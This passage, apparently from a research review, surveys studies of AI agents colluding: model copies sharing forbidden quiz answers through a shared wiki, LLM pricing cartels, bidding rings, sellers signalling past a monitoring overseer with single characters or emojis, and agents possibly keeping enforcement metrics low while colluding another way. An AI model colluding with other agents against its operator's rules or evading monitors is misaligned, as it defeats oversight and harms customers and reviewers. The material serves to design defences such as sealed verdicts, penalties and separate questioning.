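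In one game with four copies, two copies wrote the answer for Kansas on a page whose title restated the question. A third copy chose the same title, read the answer and used it. The fourth looked under "Kansas", found nothing and guessed.

Tan and colleagues call each round in which a copy needs an answer a *chance*. A *use* is a chance in which the copy finds the answer in another copy's note and gives it. Then

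collusion rate = uses / chances

In the four-copy game, the copies used two of their eight chances to collude, a rate of 25%. The share of games with any collusion would have been less informative, because bigger games offer more chances to collude. For one model, that share had already reached 99% with 16 copies.

### More copies, more collusion

Tan and colleagues ran five open models, which anyone can download, at every group size. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

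| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Answers that holders posted, with 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% | 62% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% | |

A game with N copies has 2N chances for a forbidden answer. On average, the copies together therefore used about 0.7 forbidden answers in a game of two and 143 in a game of 128. With 64 times as many copies, there were about 200 times as many forbidden answers.

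The models differ mostly in how often copies post the answers they hold. Qwen3-32B copies rarely posted, so there was little for other copies to find. Qwen3-4B copies nearly always posted but often didn't use what they found. Many also posted guesses, which misled others. In runs with 16 copies, Qwen3-4B copies repeated another copy's wrong number in 22% of the cases where they could have. The collusion rate doesn't count these wrong answers.

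Collusion grows with the group because a copy needs only one match. If each of h copies that hold the answer has probability π of posting it under the title that a given copy reads, the probability that at least one did is

1 − (1 − π)^h

However, using the same π for every reader overestimates collusion. In pairs, Qwen3-8B copies colluded in 21% of opportunities. From this rate, the formula gives 85% with eight holders, but the measured rate with 16 copies was 58%. Some copies look under popular titles and others under titles that nobody else uses, and extra holders hardly help the second kind. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated π separately for each reader in the pairs, allowed for wrong guesses, and averaged the results, which gave 56%.

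For groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, predictions made this way were off by a median of one to two points. An operator could therefore run pairs, which takes much less compute, to estimate how much a group of up to 16 would collude. For groups of 64 and 128, the median error was 7 points, and the predictions were usually too low.

### What stands out, and what others have done

Pairs of copies reveal what Tan and colleagues call *default salience*, meaning the options a copy finds obvious when it has no trace of the others' behaviour to go on. Default salience comes from the model's weights and instructions. About half of the titles that Qwen3-8B copies chose consisted of the state's name and "construction occupation share", which is close to the question's wording. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions tend to find the same titles obvious, so they can choose the same title without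 arranging to.

Large groups add *precedent*, which is what others have visibly done. In pairs of Gemma copies, some copies read a page in the first round and received their first answer to share in the second, and only 20% of them posted it. When Tan and colleagues copied a real page from a 64-copy game onto the wiki before the pair started, 63% posted it, close to the 67% in the large games.

These Gemma copies were apparently following a custom rather than returning a favour. In a further test, they posted 42% of the time when the page had the answer they needed, but 65% of the time when the same notes concerned a different state.

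Precedent affected Qwen3-8B in another way. In pairs, 23% of the copies that needed an answer in the second round guessed without reading anything. All of them had earlier read a page that contained only their own notes. In groups of 128, few copies found such a page, and only 1% guessed without reading. Tan and colleagues came up with this explanation after their prediction failed, so it still needs a new test. Qwen3-14B was the exception among the five models, colluding slightly less in large groups than expected from its behavior in pairs.

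Agents also followed precedent on the real wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the agents' tasks. When an agent added to an existing page, it had about a 20% chance of choosing a page that had received 20 of the last 100 edits. Agents also built their usernames from pieces of recent ones. If 20% of recent names contained "Scout", about 20% of new names did too. When the most common wording on a page differed from the most common wording in recent edits elsewhere, agents editing that page followed its wording 72% of the time.

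De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can set the convention for everyone who follows. An outsider could use this to steer the agents without access to the models. The logs show only what each agent could have read, so some of the resemblance may have other causes. Still, a simple simulation, in which agents only copied recent edits or made new pages, closely reproduced how many agents gathered on each page.

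An operator can remove precedent by clearing the shared store before each batch, but the copies in the next batch will still find the same titles obvious. If the work requires a shared store, the operator can divide it. On the averages above, the collusion rate of 128 copies would fall from 56% to 39% if each group of 16 had its own store, and to 17% if each pair did.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to stronger models. Tan and colleagues tested the rule on groups of more than 16 copies only with open models of up to 32 billion weights. They also ran 64 copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without the rule, and the collusion rate was 63%, compared with a predicted 54%. It was also harder for agents to meet in the quiz than on the real wiki, where they could look up recent edits.

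### Forbidding collusion, and choosing a model that obeys

Tan and colleagues also ran 16 copies of each of 14 models with and without the rule against sharing. The rule lowered collusion in eight models, by 7 to 55 percentage points, made no clear difference in four and raised it in two. Gemma colluded at 73% of its opportunities with the rule and 62% without it. Perhaps the rule gave the copies the idea of sharing, but the experiment didn't test this.

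Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule. Without it, they settled on a single title, posted every answer they had and colluded in 55% of opportunities. An obedient model may still be very good at coordinating, so preventing collusion would depend on the operator having thought of the right rule. The rule's wording also mattered. In pairs, Opus 4.6 posted nothing when the rule banned only sharing, but posted 57% of its answers when the rule banned only using others' answers, though copies then colluded in just 5% of opportunities.

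Collusion did not increase with capability, which Tan and colleagues measured by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without the rule, collusion showed no clear trend with accuracy. With the rule, more accurate models colluded less, but this trend depended on the four Claude models in the sample.

The newest Claude models tested, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, colluded in at most 0.1% of chances, with or without the rule. They hardly used the wiki, and Haiku 5.5 left blank 97% of the answers it lacked. That was the right thing to do in this quiz, but the result is little evidence of how these models would behave in a job that requires them to read and write in a shared store all day.

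### Why a mixed group finds fewer matches

Adding a second model weakens default salience, because the two models tend to choose different titles. Gemma's most common title was the state's name followed by "Construction Employment Share". It made up 76% of Gemma's titles but only 3% of Qwen3-8B's, and Gemma never used Qwen3-8B's most common title.

Let p_t be the share of Qwen3-8B's titles that are title t, and q_t the share of Gemma's. If two copies choose independently, the probability that they pick the same title is

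- M_QQ = Σ p_t² = 0.30 for two Qwen copies;
- M_GG = Σ q_t² = 0.64 for two Gemma copies;
- M_QG = Σ p_t q_t = 0.054 for one of each.

Now suppose a fraction x of the group runs Gemma. Two copies drawn at random are both Qwen with probability (1 − x)², both Gemma with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Their chance of a match is

f(x) = (1 − x)² M_QQ + 2x(1 − x) M_QG + x² M_GG

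If mixing made no difference, the match rate would be the weighted average of the two single-model groups:

w(x) = (1 − x) M_QQ + x M_GG

Both (1 − x) − (1 − x)² and x − x² equal x(1 − x), so subtracting f(x) from w(x) gives

w(x) − f(x) = x(1 − x) D, where D = M_QQ + M_GG − 2M_QG

D also equals Σ (p_t − q_t)². As a sum of squares, it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two models are equally likely to choose any given title. Mixing therefore never raises the match rate above the weighted average.

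For an even mix, x is 0.5 and the weighted average is (0.30 + 0.64)/2 = 0.47. D is 0.30 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.054 ≈ 0.83, so the shortfall is 0.25 × 0.83 ≈ 0.21. The match rate is therefore about 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26, little more than half the weighted average.

The collusion rate falls by much less than the match rate, since a copy needs to match only one of many holders.

| Group | Collusion rate |
|---|---|
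| 8 Qwen3-8B | 49% |
| 16 Qwen3-8B | 58% |
| 8 Qwen3-8B and 8 Gemma | 60% |
| 8 Gemma | 62% |
| 16 Gemma | 73% |

The even mix of 16 colluded 6 points less than the average of the two single-model groups of 16. It behaved roughly like two separate groups of eight, because copies found answers mostly on pages written by their own model. Tan and colleagues' other two-model mixes of 16 all fell below the weighted average too, by 2 to 8 points, and mixes of three models fell 9 to 16 points below it.

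The effect of mixing models depends on which group the mix replaces. Swapping half of 16 Gemma copies for Qwen3-8B lowered the collusion rate from 73% to 60%, but swapping half of 16 Qwen3-8B copies for Gemma left it about the same. Adding eight Gemma copies to a group of eight Qwen3-8B copies raised the rate from 49% to 60%. Running 16 copies of Qwen3-32B instead gave a rate of 3%. Choosing a less collusive model can therefore reduce collusion much more than mixing, if that model is good enough for the work.

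### Which differences weaken a price cartel

Unlike participants in the quiz, pricing agents gain by refusing to collude, because they can undercut their rivals and take their customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues ran such agents for up to 1,000 rounds, ten times for each combination. The agents didn't know how demand depended on price, but they normally saw their own results and their rivals' past prices. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level with two sellers.

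| Difference between the sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| None: the same model, and both value future profit | 22% |
| One counts only the current round's profit | 10% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One is a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One is a Q-learning program with a fixed table | 2% |
| One model has 32 billion weights, the other 14 billion | 21% |

In theory, the threat of punishment deters only a patient seller, one that values future profit, so a seller that values only the current round's profit should break the cartel completely. In the experiment, about half of the price rise remained, because the patient seller settled somewhat above the competitive price and the other charged just less than the patient seller.

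Pairing models of different sizes raised the average time to agreement from 195 rounds to 458 but hardly affected the final price. In one run that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually learned to follow. An operator who pairs a large worker with a small reviewer to save money shouldn't expect the difference in size to prevent collusion.

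Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient sellers raised prices by 57%. Prices still rose by 36% when one seller considered only current profit, and by 42% when one couldn't see the other's prices. These differences between the sellers removed less than two fifths of the price rise in GPT-5-mini, compared with more than half in the first model. A simple instruction to avoid collusion worked far better than either, bringing the two patient sellers' prices to 29% below the competitive level, nearly down to cost.

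More sellers also made agreement harder. Two or three sellers settled on a price in about 200 rounds, four took 542, and five never settled. Keppo and colleagues report price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers. But they measure all three rises against the competitive price for two sellers, and competition among more sellers should lower that price. The table instead compares each group's price with the competitive price for that number of sellers, calculated from Keppo and colleagues' demand formula.

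| Sellers | Price reached | Rise over the two-seller competitive price | Competitive price for this number | Rise over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, four sellers overcharged about as much as two, and five still charged well above the competitive price. Having more sellers helped customers less than the reported figures suggest.

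Adding agents made collusion harder in the cartel experiment, because a cartel needs nearly every seller to hold the price and each extra seller might undercut it. It made collusion easier in the quiz, where a copy needs only one other copy to have posted under the right title and each extra copy is another possible source. Code review can resemble either case. Adding reviewers makes collusion harder if every reviewer must approve a change, but if all of them can write to the same store, it also becomes easier for any one of them to find a partner.

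### Are other models different enough?

Mixing models works only to the extent that they differ, and many developers train on much of the same internet text. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models open questions, such as to name any city, and told them to match another model's answer. Copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and different models 52%, compared with 31% for people. Without the instruction to match, different models still agreed 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people.

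With these averages, the mixing formula gives an even mix of two models a match rate of 62%, compared with 72% for a single model. This 10-point shortfall is about half of what Tan and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B and Gemma. Some cities are obvious choices, though, while a wiki title can vary in wording and capital letters.

Different models can also settle on clashing conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other tries to guess which it is. The first player can pay to let the other see the animal, or can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off. When Gemini 3 Pro played with GPT-5.2, Gemini used "on" for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. More capable models were not reliably better at this game,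 so an operator can't assume that stronger models will clash either less or more.

An operator can't reliably tell from developers' names which models will make different choices. In the data from Tan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two sizes from the same family, chose the same title only 2.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Gemma, from different developers, matched 45% of the time, more often than two copies of Qwen3-32B did (36%). The figures for Qwen3-32B rest on only 189 titles, but an operator would still do better to measure the overlap than to infer it from the developer's name.

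A second model is also meant to catch honest mistakes that the first misses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. These figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three independent forecasters each give a 20% chance to an event that then happens, all three are off by 80 percentage points.

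*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by checking how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It found that accurate models agreed on their errors more than weaker ones did, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. An operator who picks the two strongest models may therefore get less independence than expected, and may have to accept a weaker reviewer to get more.

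A weaker model can be a better reviewer than another copy of the worker's model if its blind spots are different. Suppose the worker has overlooked 100 flaws. Another copy might catch only 30 of them because it shares many of the worker's blind spots, while a weaker model with different blind spots might catch 50. If the weaker model shares them too, it might catch only 20, fewer than the copy. The operator can compare the two reviewers by testing both on flaws that the worker is known to have missed, since their scores on flaws in general don't measure this.

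A weak reviewer paired with a strong one does the least harm when both must approve, because the weak one can then only add objections, some of which will be false alarms.

Operators might also get some of the benefit of mixing models by giving copies of one model different instructions. When Tan and colleagues removed one irrelevant line from the notes of Qwen3-8B pairs, the share of copies choosing the most common title rose from 47% to 62%, so small differences in context can apparently change what stands out. Copies might match less often if only some of them had the extra line, but nobody has yet tested this on a large group.

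## Hiding participants' moves from one another

The operator can't separate agents that bid for the same item, sell to the same customers or vote on the same change, but can decide what each learns about the others' moves, and when. Auctioneers face the same problem with *rings*, groups of bidders who agree not to compete with each other and then share what they save.

### A ring of two bidders

Suppose two members of a ring value an item at 10 and 8, and an outsider values it at 5. In a *second-price sealed-bid auction*, everyone bids at the same time, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids affect whether they win but not what they pay, so they can safely bid what the item is worth to them.

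Without the ring, the stronger member bids 10, wins and pays 8. With the ring, the weaker member stays out, and the stronger one still bids 10 but pays only 5. The weaker member gains nothing by cheating, because to win it would have to bid more than 10 and then pay 10 for an item it values at 8.

In a *first-price sealed-bid auction*, the winner pays its own bid. The outsider won't bid more than 5, so the ring does best if its stronger member bids 5.01. But the weaker member can then secretly bid 5.02, win, and make a profit of 2.98. The stronger member could prevent this by bidding 8, but that is what it would have paid without a ring. It could also pay the weaker member to stay out, but that would cost at least 2.98 of the 2.99 the ring saves.

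Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that ring agreements are stable in second-price and open ascending auctions, but that ring members have a reason to cheat in first-price sealed auctions. Marshall and Marx (2007), in *Bidder Collusion*, found that a ring that includes only some of the bidders can capture the whole gain from collusion in a second-price auction, but sometimes gains nothing in a first-price one. The result depends largely on whether the ring controls its members' bids or can only recommend them.

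Open ascending auctions resemble the second-price case. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies language models as bidders in a clock auction in which the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. Bidders don't learn when others leave, but the stronger ring member can stay in until the price reaches 10, so the weaker one still can't profit by cheating.

This assumes that each member wants the profit for itself. The two members could instead be copies of one model that care only about their combined profit. In the first-price auction, they make 4.99 together if the weaker copy stays out and 2.98 if it cheats. The weaker copy therefore has no reason to cheat, so sealing the bids doesn't help the seller.

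### Signals in open auctions

Open auctions also let bidders send each other messages through their bids. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells many regional radio licences at once, and bidding stays open on all of them until nobody raises a bid on any. In the 1990s, bidders could see who had made each bid. Cramton and Schwartz examined a sale that ran from 1996 to 1997 in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002).

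In that sale, two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod could see from the last three digits why it was being outbid, and it stopped bidding for the Rochester licence. The threat cost US West nothing, because McLeod then outbid it in Iowa. Only a small fraction of bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated in this way, but they won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it.

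The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of permitted amounts, which removed the spare digits. A bid on a rival's licence can still be a threat if the rival knows who made it, so the FCC also began hiding bidders' identities during some auctions, including a large one in 2008.

Anonymity would have achieved little in Germany's 1999 sale of ten blocks of mobile spectrum, which Klemperer describes in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002). There were only two serious bidders, Mannesmann and T-Mobil. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last, so the minimum next bid on the cheaper blocks was almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil took this as an offer to split the blocks evenly at that price. It raised the bids on the cheaper five and left the others alone, and the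 auction ended after two rounds.

Hiding bids also deprives honest bidders of information. Nobody knows exactly what a radio licence will earn, so when a well-informed rival keeps bidding, others have reason to think the licence is valuable. Without that evidence, bidders hold back for fear of overpaying. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) showed that when a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by others more likely, an open ascending auction brings in at least as much on average as a sealed one. The FCC limited this loss of information by showing prices and hiding only bidders' names. Bidders could still see that somebody valued a licence highly, but not whether it was a company whose judgement they trusted.

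Regulators can also restrict talk about future moves. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises through public announcements. The Commission made them stop publishing price intentions they were not bound to keep.

### Rules that leave colluders nothing to gain

Economists have also designed *collusion-proof mechanisms*, rules under which colluders can't do better together than they would by acting honestly. The designer has to make assumptions about what the colluders know and which promises they can enforce. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, assume that colluders can make secret agreements, including payments to each other, and that somebody enforces them. But each colluder knows only its own costs or values, so they must also persuade each other to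 be truthful, which makes agreement harder.

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) showed that in many settings the designer loses nothing to collusion. In outline, the payments leave the designer equally well off whatever the participants report, so a joint lie can't shift a loss onto the designer. A simplified version for code review would split ten points between the worker and the reviewer. If the reviewer reports a real bug, the reviewer gets seven points and the worker three. Otherwise each gets five. Staying silent about a real bug would therefore gain the worker two points and lose the reviewer two, so no bribe can leave both better off. This holds even if the two know everything about each other.

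Fixing the pair's total means the operator can't use points to reward both agents for good work. The scheme also fails if the agents care more about getting the bug through than about points. Che and Kim's first result assumes that participants can't collude over whether to take part. In *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions* (2009), they dropped that assumption and found that the seller must then sometimes refuse to sell to colluding bidders.

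### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents couldn't exchange messages. Each saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 1.92.

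GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions tested, with 21 runs of each. Both sets told the agent to maximise long-run profit. Prices averaged 1.69 when the instructions added that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. They were substantially higher, in some runs above 1.92, when the instructions instead added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. Fish and colleagues repeated the test with these latter instructions on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and prices averaged 1.79.

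Fear of price wars explains part of this. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a higher price. A rival can respond to a price cut with a price war only if it notices the cut, so hiding prices might weaken this fear.

In one experiment with sealed bids, two agents that valued an item equally bid for it in 300 first-price auctions in a row. After each auction, they learned whether they had won and how much they would have needed to bid to win. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. When the instructions stressed the benefit of low payments, agents earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6% when the instructions stressed winning. Sealing the bids therefore did not guarantee competitive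 bidding when the same two agents met repeatedly and saw the results.

High prices and low bids don't by themselves show that agents are enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. Of nine pricing agents built on models without special training for the task, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Prices that move together are weak evidence of enforcement, because even a seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 29–44% of a rival's cut.

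Another model, Qwen3-8B, charged far more than the monopoly price, but when a rival cut its price, it matched only 9% of the cut. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, its price relative to those amounts fell to about the monopoly level, so it was apparently responding to the size of the numbers. Hiding a rival's price would have little effect on an agent like this, because it hardly reacts to that price. An operator can run the same test on its own agents before changing what they see.

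When agents do watch each other, hiding moves makes it safer to cheat. Keppo and colleagues put this in a formula. Let ρ be the probability that a partner notices a betrayal, and use the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 5 for betraying, 3 for keeping the agreement and 1 after it breaks down. Collusion then lasts only if the probability of another round, δ, satisfies

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / [(5 − 3) + ρ(3 − 1)] = 1/(1 + ρ)

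The threshold is 0.5 when partners notice every betrayal and about 0.91 when they notice one in ten. If they never notice, no value below 1 is high enough.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding one seller's past prices from the other removed about two thirds of the price rise. The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices still saw its own sales, which fall when a rival undercuts it, so ρ was probably well above zero. The experiment didn't test hiding prices from both sellers.

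### Chat between sellers

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a market in which both sides make offers. Five sellers with costs of $80 traded with five buyers who valued each unit at $100, and all ten were language models. Whenever a bid met or exceeded an asking price, a trade took place at a price midway between the two. The competitive price was $90. The agents could see the current offers throughout the 30 rounds.

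In most conditions, the sellers could also send each other a message every round. In some, a "message from the CEO" threatened to decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy profit margins. In others, an overseer model read the messages, and the sellers knew it. If the overseer found clear collusion, all sellers could send at most five characters per message from then on.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval |
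|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 |
| Chat and overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 |
| Chat and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 |
| Chat, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 |

Sellers coordinated more when they could chat, but the effect on trade prices is uncertain because the first two intervals overlap. Sellers who could chat asked for higher prices but earned less in total on average. The overseer lowered prices, but had almost no effect when the CEO pressed for profit. An operator that rewards agents heavily for results may therefore make its own monitoring ineffective.

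The five-character limit did not stop the signalling, because sellers could still choose which characters to send. They sent "~", which could mean holding prices steady, and "↓", which could mean lowering them. Some sent emojis. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that sellers can signal without any messages, for example by lowering an asking price by one cent while the market is quiet, much as bidders in the spectrum auctions signalled with spare digits.

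### Warnings and fines

In a *Cournot* market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had LLM agents run two firms with two products to make. They found that the agents divided the market between them, even though nobody had told them to and they couldn't send each other messages.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to compare three sets of rules. The first had no rule against collusion. The second added a written ban to each agent's prompt. The third used a program that checked output for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product. The program issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Every round, it also sent the agents their status and explained how to restore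 it. There were 90 runs under each set of rules, using three models alone and in mixed pairs.

Collusion was severe in 50% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The improvement with the ban was too small and inconsistent to rely on, and GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more when the ban was in place. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that an instruction to avoid collusion worked very well on GPT-5 Mini in a pricing game. An operator therefore can't assume a ban that works in one task will work in another.

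The enforcement program was busy: it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain its effect with a simple condition. If collusion brings an extra profit of Δπ per round, and colluders face a penalty S with probability p, the penalty deters them when

pS ≥ Δπ

For example, if collusion earns an extra 100 and the program catches one case in four, the penalty must cost at least 400.

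The result has two weaknesses. The program punished firms for specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to assess collusion. Agents that learned to keep both measures under the program's limits would look competitive even if they had found another way to collude. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the status messages.

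*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested fines without such messages. The study used DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' pricing market, with seven runs of each version. The average price was 1.73 when the agents were instructed to avoid undermining profitability. A warning that regulators were monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58. A penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge lowered it to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The agents saw only their reduced profits and apparently never recognised the penalty.

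In Cahyono's review game, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect. Garra's penalty may have worked because it rose and fell with the price, so agents could find a more profitable price by trial and error over 300 rounds. Setting that penalty also required knowing the competitive price, and an operator of code reviewers has no similar benchmark for how many approvals are too many.

Replacing the instruction with the one about undercutting, without any regulator, lowered the average price to 1.40, a larger drop than either the warning or the penalty produced. Operators may reduce collusion more by describing the competitive behaviour they want than by threatening agents that collude.

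### Sealed submissions for agents

For code review, the auction results suggest giving every reviewer the same change at the same time and collecting all verdicts before revealing any. If reviewers can see each other's votes, a colluder can stay silent about a bug until another reviewer reports it, then report it too. Reporting first therefore gains a colluder little, because its partners can immediately follow. If verdicts are sealed, a reward for being the only reviewer to report a bug gives each colluder a reason to report it while the others stay silent.

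The procedure is easy to build. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) runs sealed auctions in which the software queries each bidder independently, and the bidder fills in two fields, a short plan and a number. An operator can use the same arrangement and pass on only the number. The study's prompt also names the other bidders, and an operator worried about collusion should leave those names out.

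As with reviews that run in sequence, the form should accept only standard entries, with no free text that other participants can read. The harness should also put the entries in a standard order and format, so that participants can't use order or spacing to signal one another.

Each participant should also submit only once. In Fish and colleagues' auctions, the bids were sealed, but the agents learned the outcome of every round, which gave them 300 chances to adjust to each other. An operator can shut down each reviewer after its verdict and hide the results from later reviewers. If reviewers need feedback to improve, the operator can give them combined results after a delay, so they can't tell how any one partner voted. With only two reviewers, though, each can work out the other's vote by subtracting its own from the total.

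Sealed verdicts have a drawback similar to hidden bids. A reviewer can't learn that a colleague has found a problem it missed, or point out that a colleague's objection is mistaken. One compromise is to lock in the sealed verdicts and then let the reviewers discuss them. The operator keeps the independent first verdicts and can look more closely at any reviewer that withdraws a valid objection during the discussion.

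The operator should still see everything, because it needs complete records to check for collusion later. In an auction, for example, the auctioneer can see bids that are hidden from other bidders. This arrangement is simplest when one organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish that case from shared platforms, where several organisations have to agree on the rules, and from open environments such as the public internet, where no central authority can impose them. A company that sends an agent into an open market can control what its own agent reveals, but not what the other agents see.

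### Which proposals have been tested

In their January 2026 mapping, Idowu and colleagues propose most of these rules for AI agents, including one-shot sealed moves, restricted message formats, delayed or combined feedback, and names that change over time. They also propose giving agents different views of the same situation, so that a colluder can't tell whether its partner has cheated or has seen something different.

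Few of these proposals have been tested directly. The mapping reports no results for changing names or delayed feedback. Keppo and colleagues' experiment with hidden prices comes closest to testing different views, and Agrawal and colleagues' five-character limit is a rough test of restricted messages.

More evidence supports penalties. Besides the two studies of language models, Idowu and colleagues describe work by Chica and colleagues (2024) on Q-learning programs that set prices for competing platforms. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty for charging above the market average increased, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

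The mapping also suggests letting new agents enter the market. Garra tested this by adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The two language models then charged 1.33 on average, below the new competitive price of about 1.38. Some of that drop came from ordinary competition with an extra seller, and the experiment can't show how much came from disrupting the pair.

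Another proposal is to reward the first colluder that breaks an agreement. Banerjee (2023) designed a rule for pricing programs that guarantees an income to the first seller to cut its price if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. In theory, every seller rushes to be first, prices fall at once, and nobody has to pay the guarantee. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might instead take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards.

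## Questioning separated copies about the same matter

Sealing bids and votes doesn't stop agents from carrying out a plan they made beforehand. If the plan relies on a false story, an operator can sometimes expose it by questioning the agents separately and comparing their answers, as police do with two suspects who share an alibi.

Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) reviewed 20 studies, most of them on pairs, in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*. Pairs of suspects who lie usually agree on a simple story before questioning, so their accounts are often as consistent as those of truthful pairs. Unexpected questions are better at telling the two apart. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes an experiment in which pairs either told the truth or lied about having had lunch together. Liars may have agreed on what they ate but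 not on who sat nearer the door. In studies of this kind, comparing answers to unexpected questions identified 60–80% of pairs correctly.

### Two provers and a verifier

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, modelled the questioning of the two suspects mathematically. A *verifier* with limited computing power has to decide whether a claim is true. Two *provers* with unlimited computing power try to convince it that the claim is true, and may be lying. They can agree on any plan beforehand, but once questioning begins they can't exchange messages or see what the verifier asks the other. The verifier chooses its questions at random and checks the answers against each other. Using more than two provers doesn't increase what the verifier can check.

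A single prover can convince the verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, while a lying prover almost always fails. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the problem), however long it takes. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) proved that two isolated provers can do the same for any claim in NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is probably much larger.

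Isolation helps because a lone prover can adapt each answer to earlier questions. To catch this, the verifier can ask one prover all its questions, then ask the other prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover sees only that question, so its answer can't depend on the rest. If the first prover's answers are consistent only because it adapts them as it goes, the second prover would answer at least one question differently. With 100 questions, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking such a question. Over 500 rounds, the chance of catching the provers is at least 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

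### Four points and three colours

Suppose that six lines connect four points, each to every other. Two provers claim to have coloured the points with three colours so that every line joins two different colours. This is impossible, because two of the four points must share a colour. That is easy to see with four points but not with thousands. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* describes a test that works for any number of points and colours.

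In each round, the verifier flips a coin. On heads, it picks a point at random and asks both provers for its colour, and their answers must match. On tails, it picks a line at random and asks each prover for the colour of a different end, and their answers must differ.

The provers' best plan is to memorise a colouring, and there are two cases:

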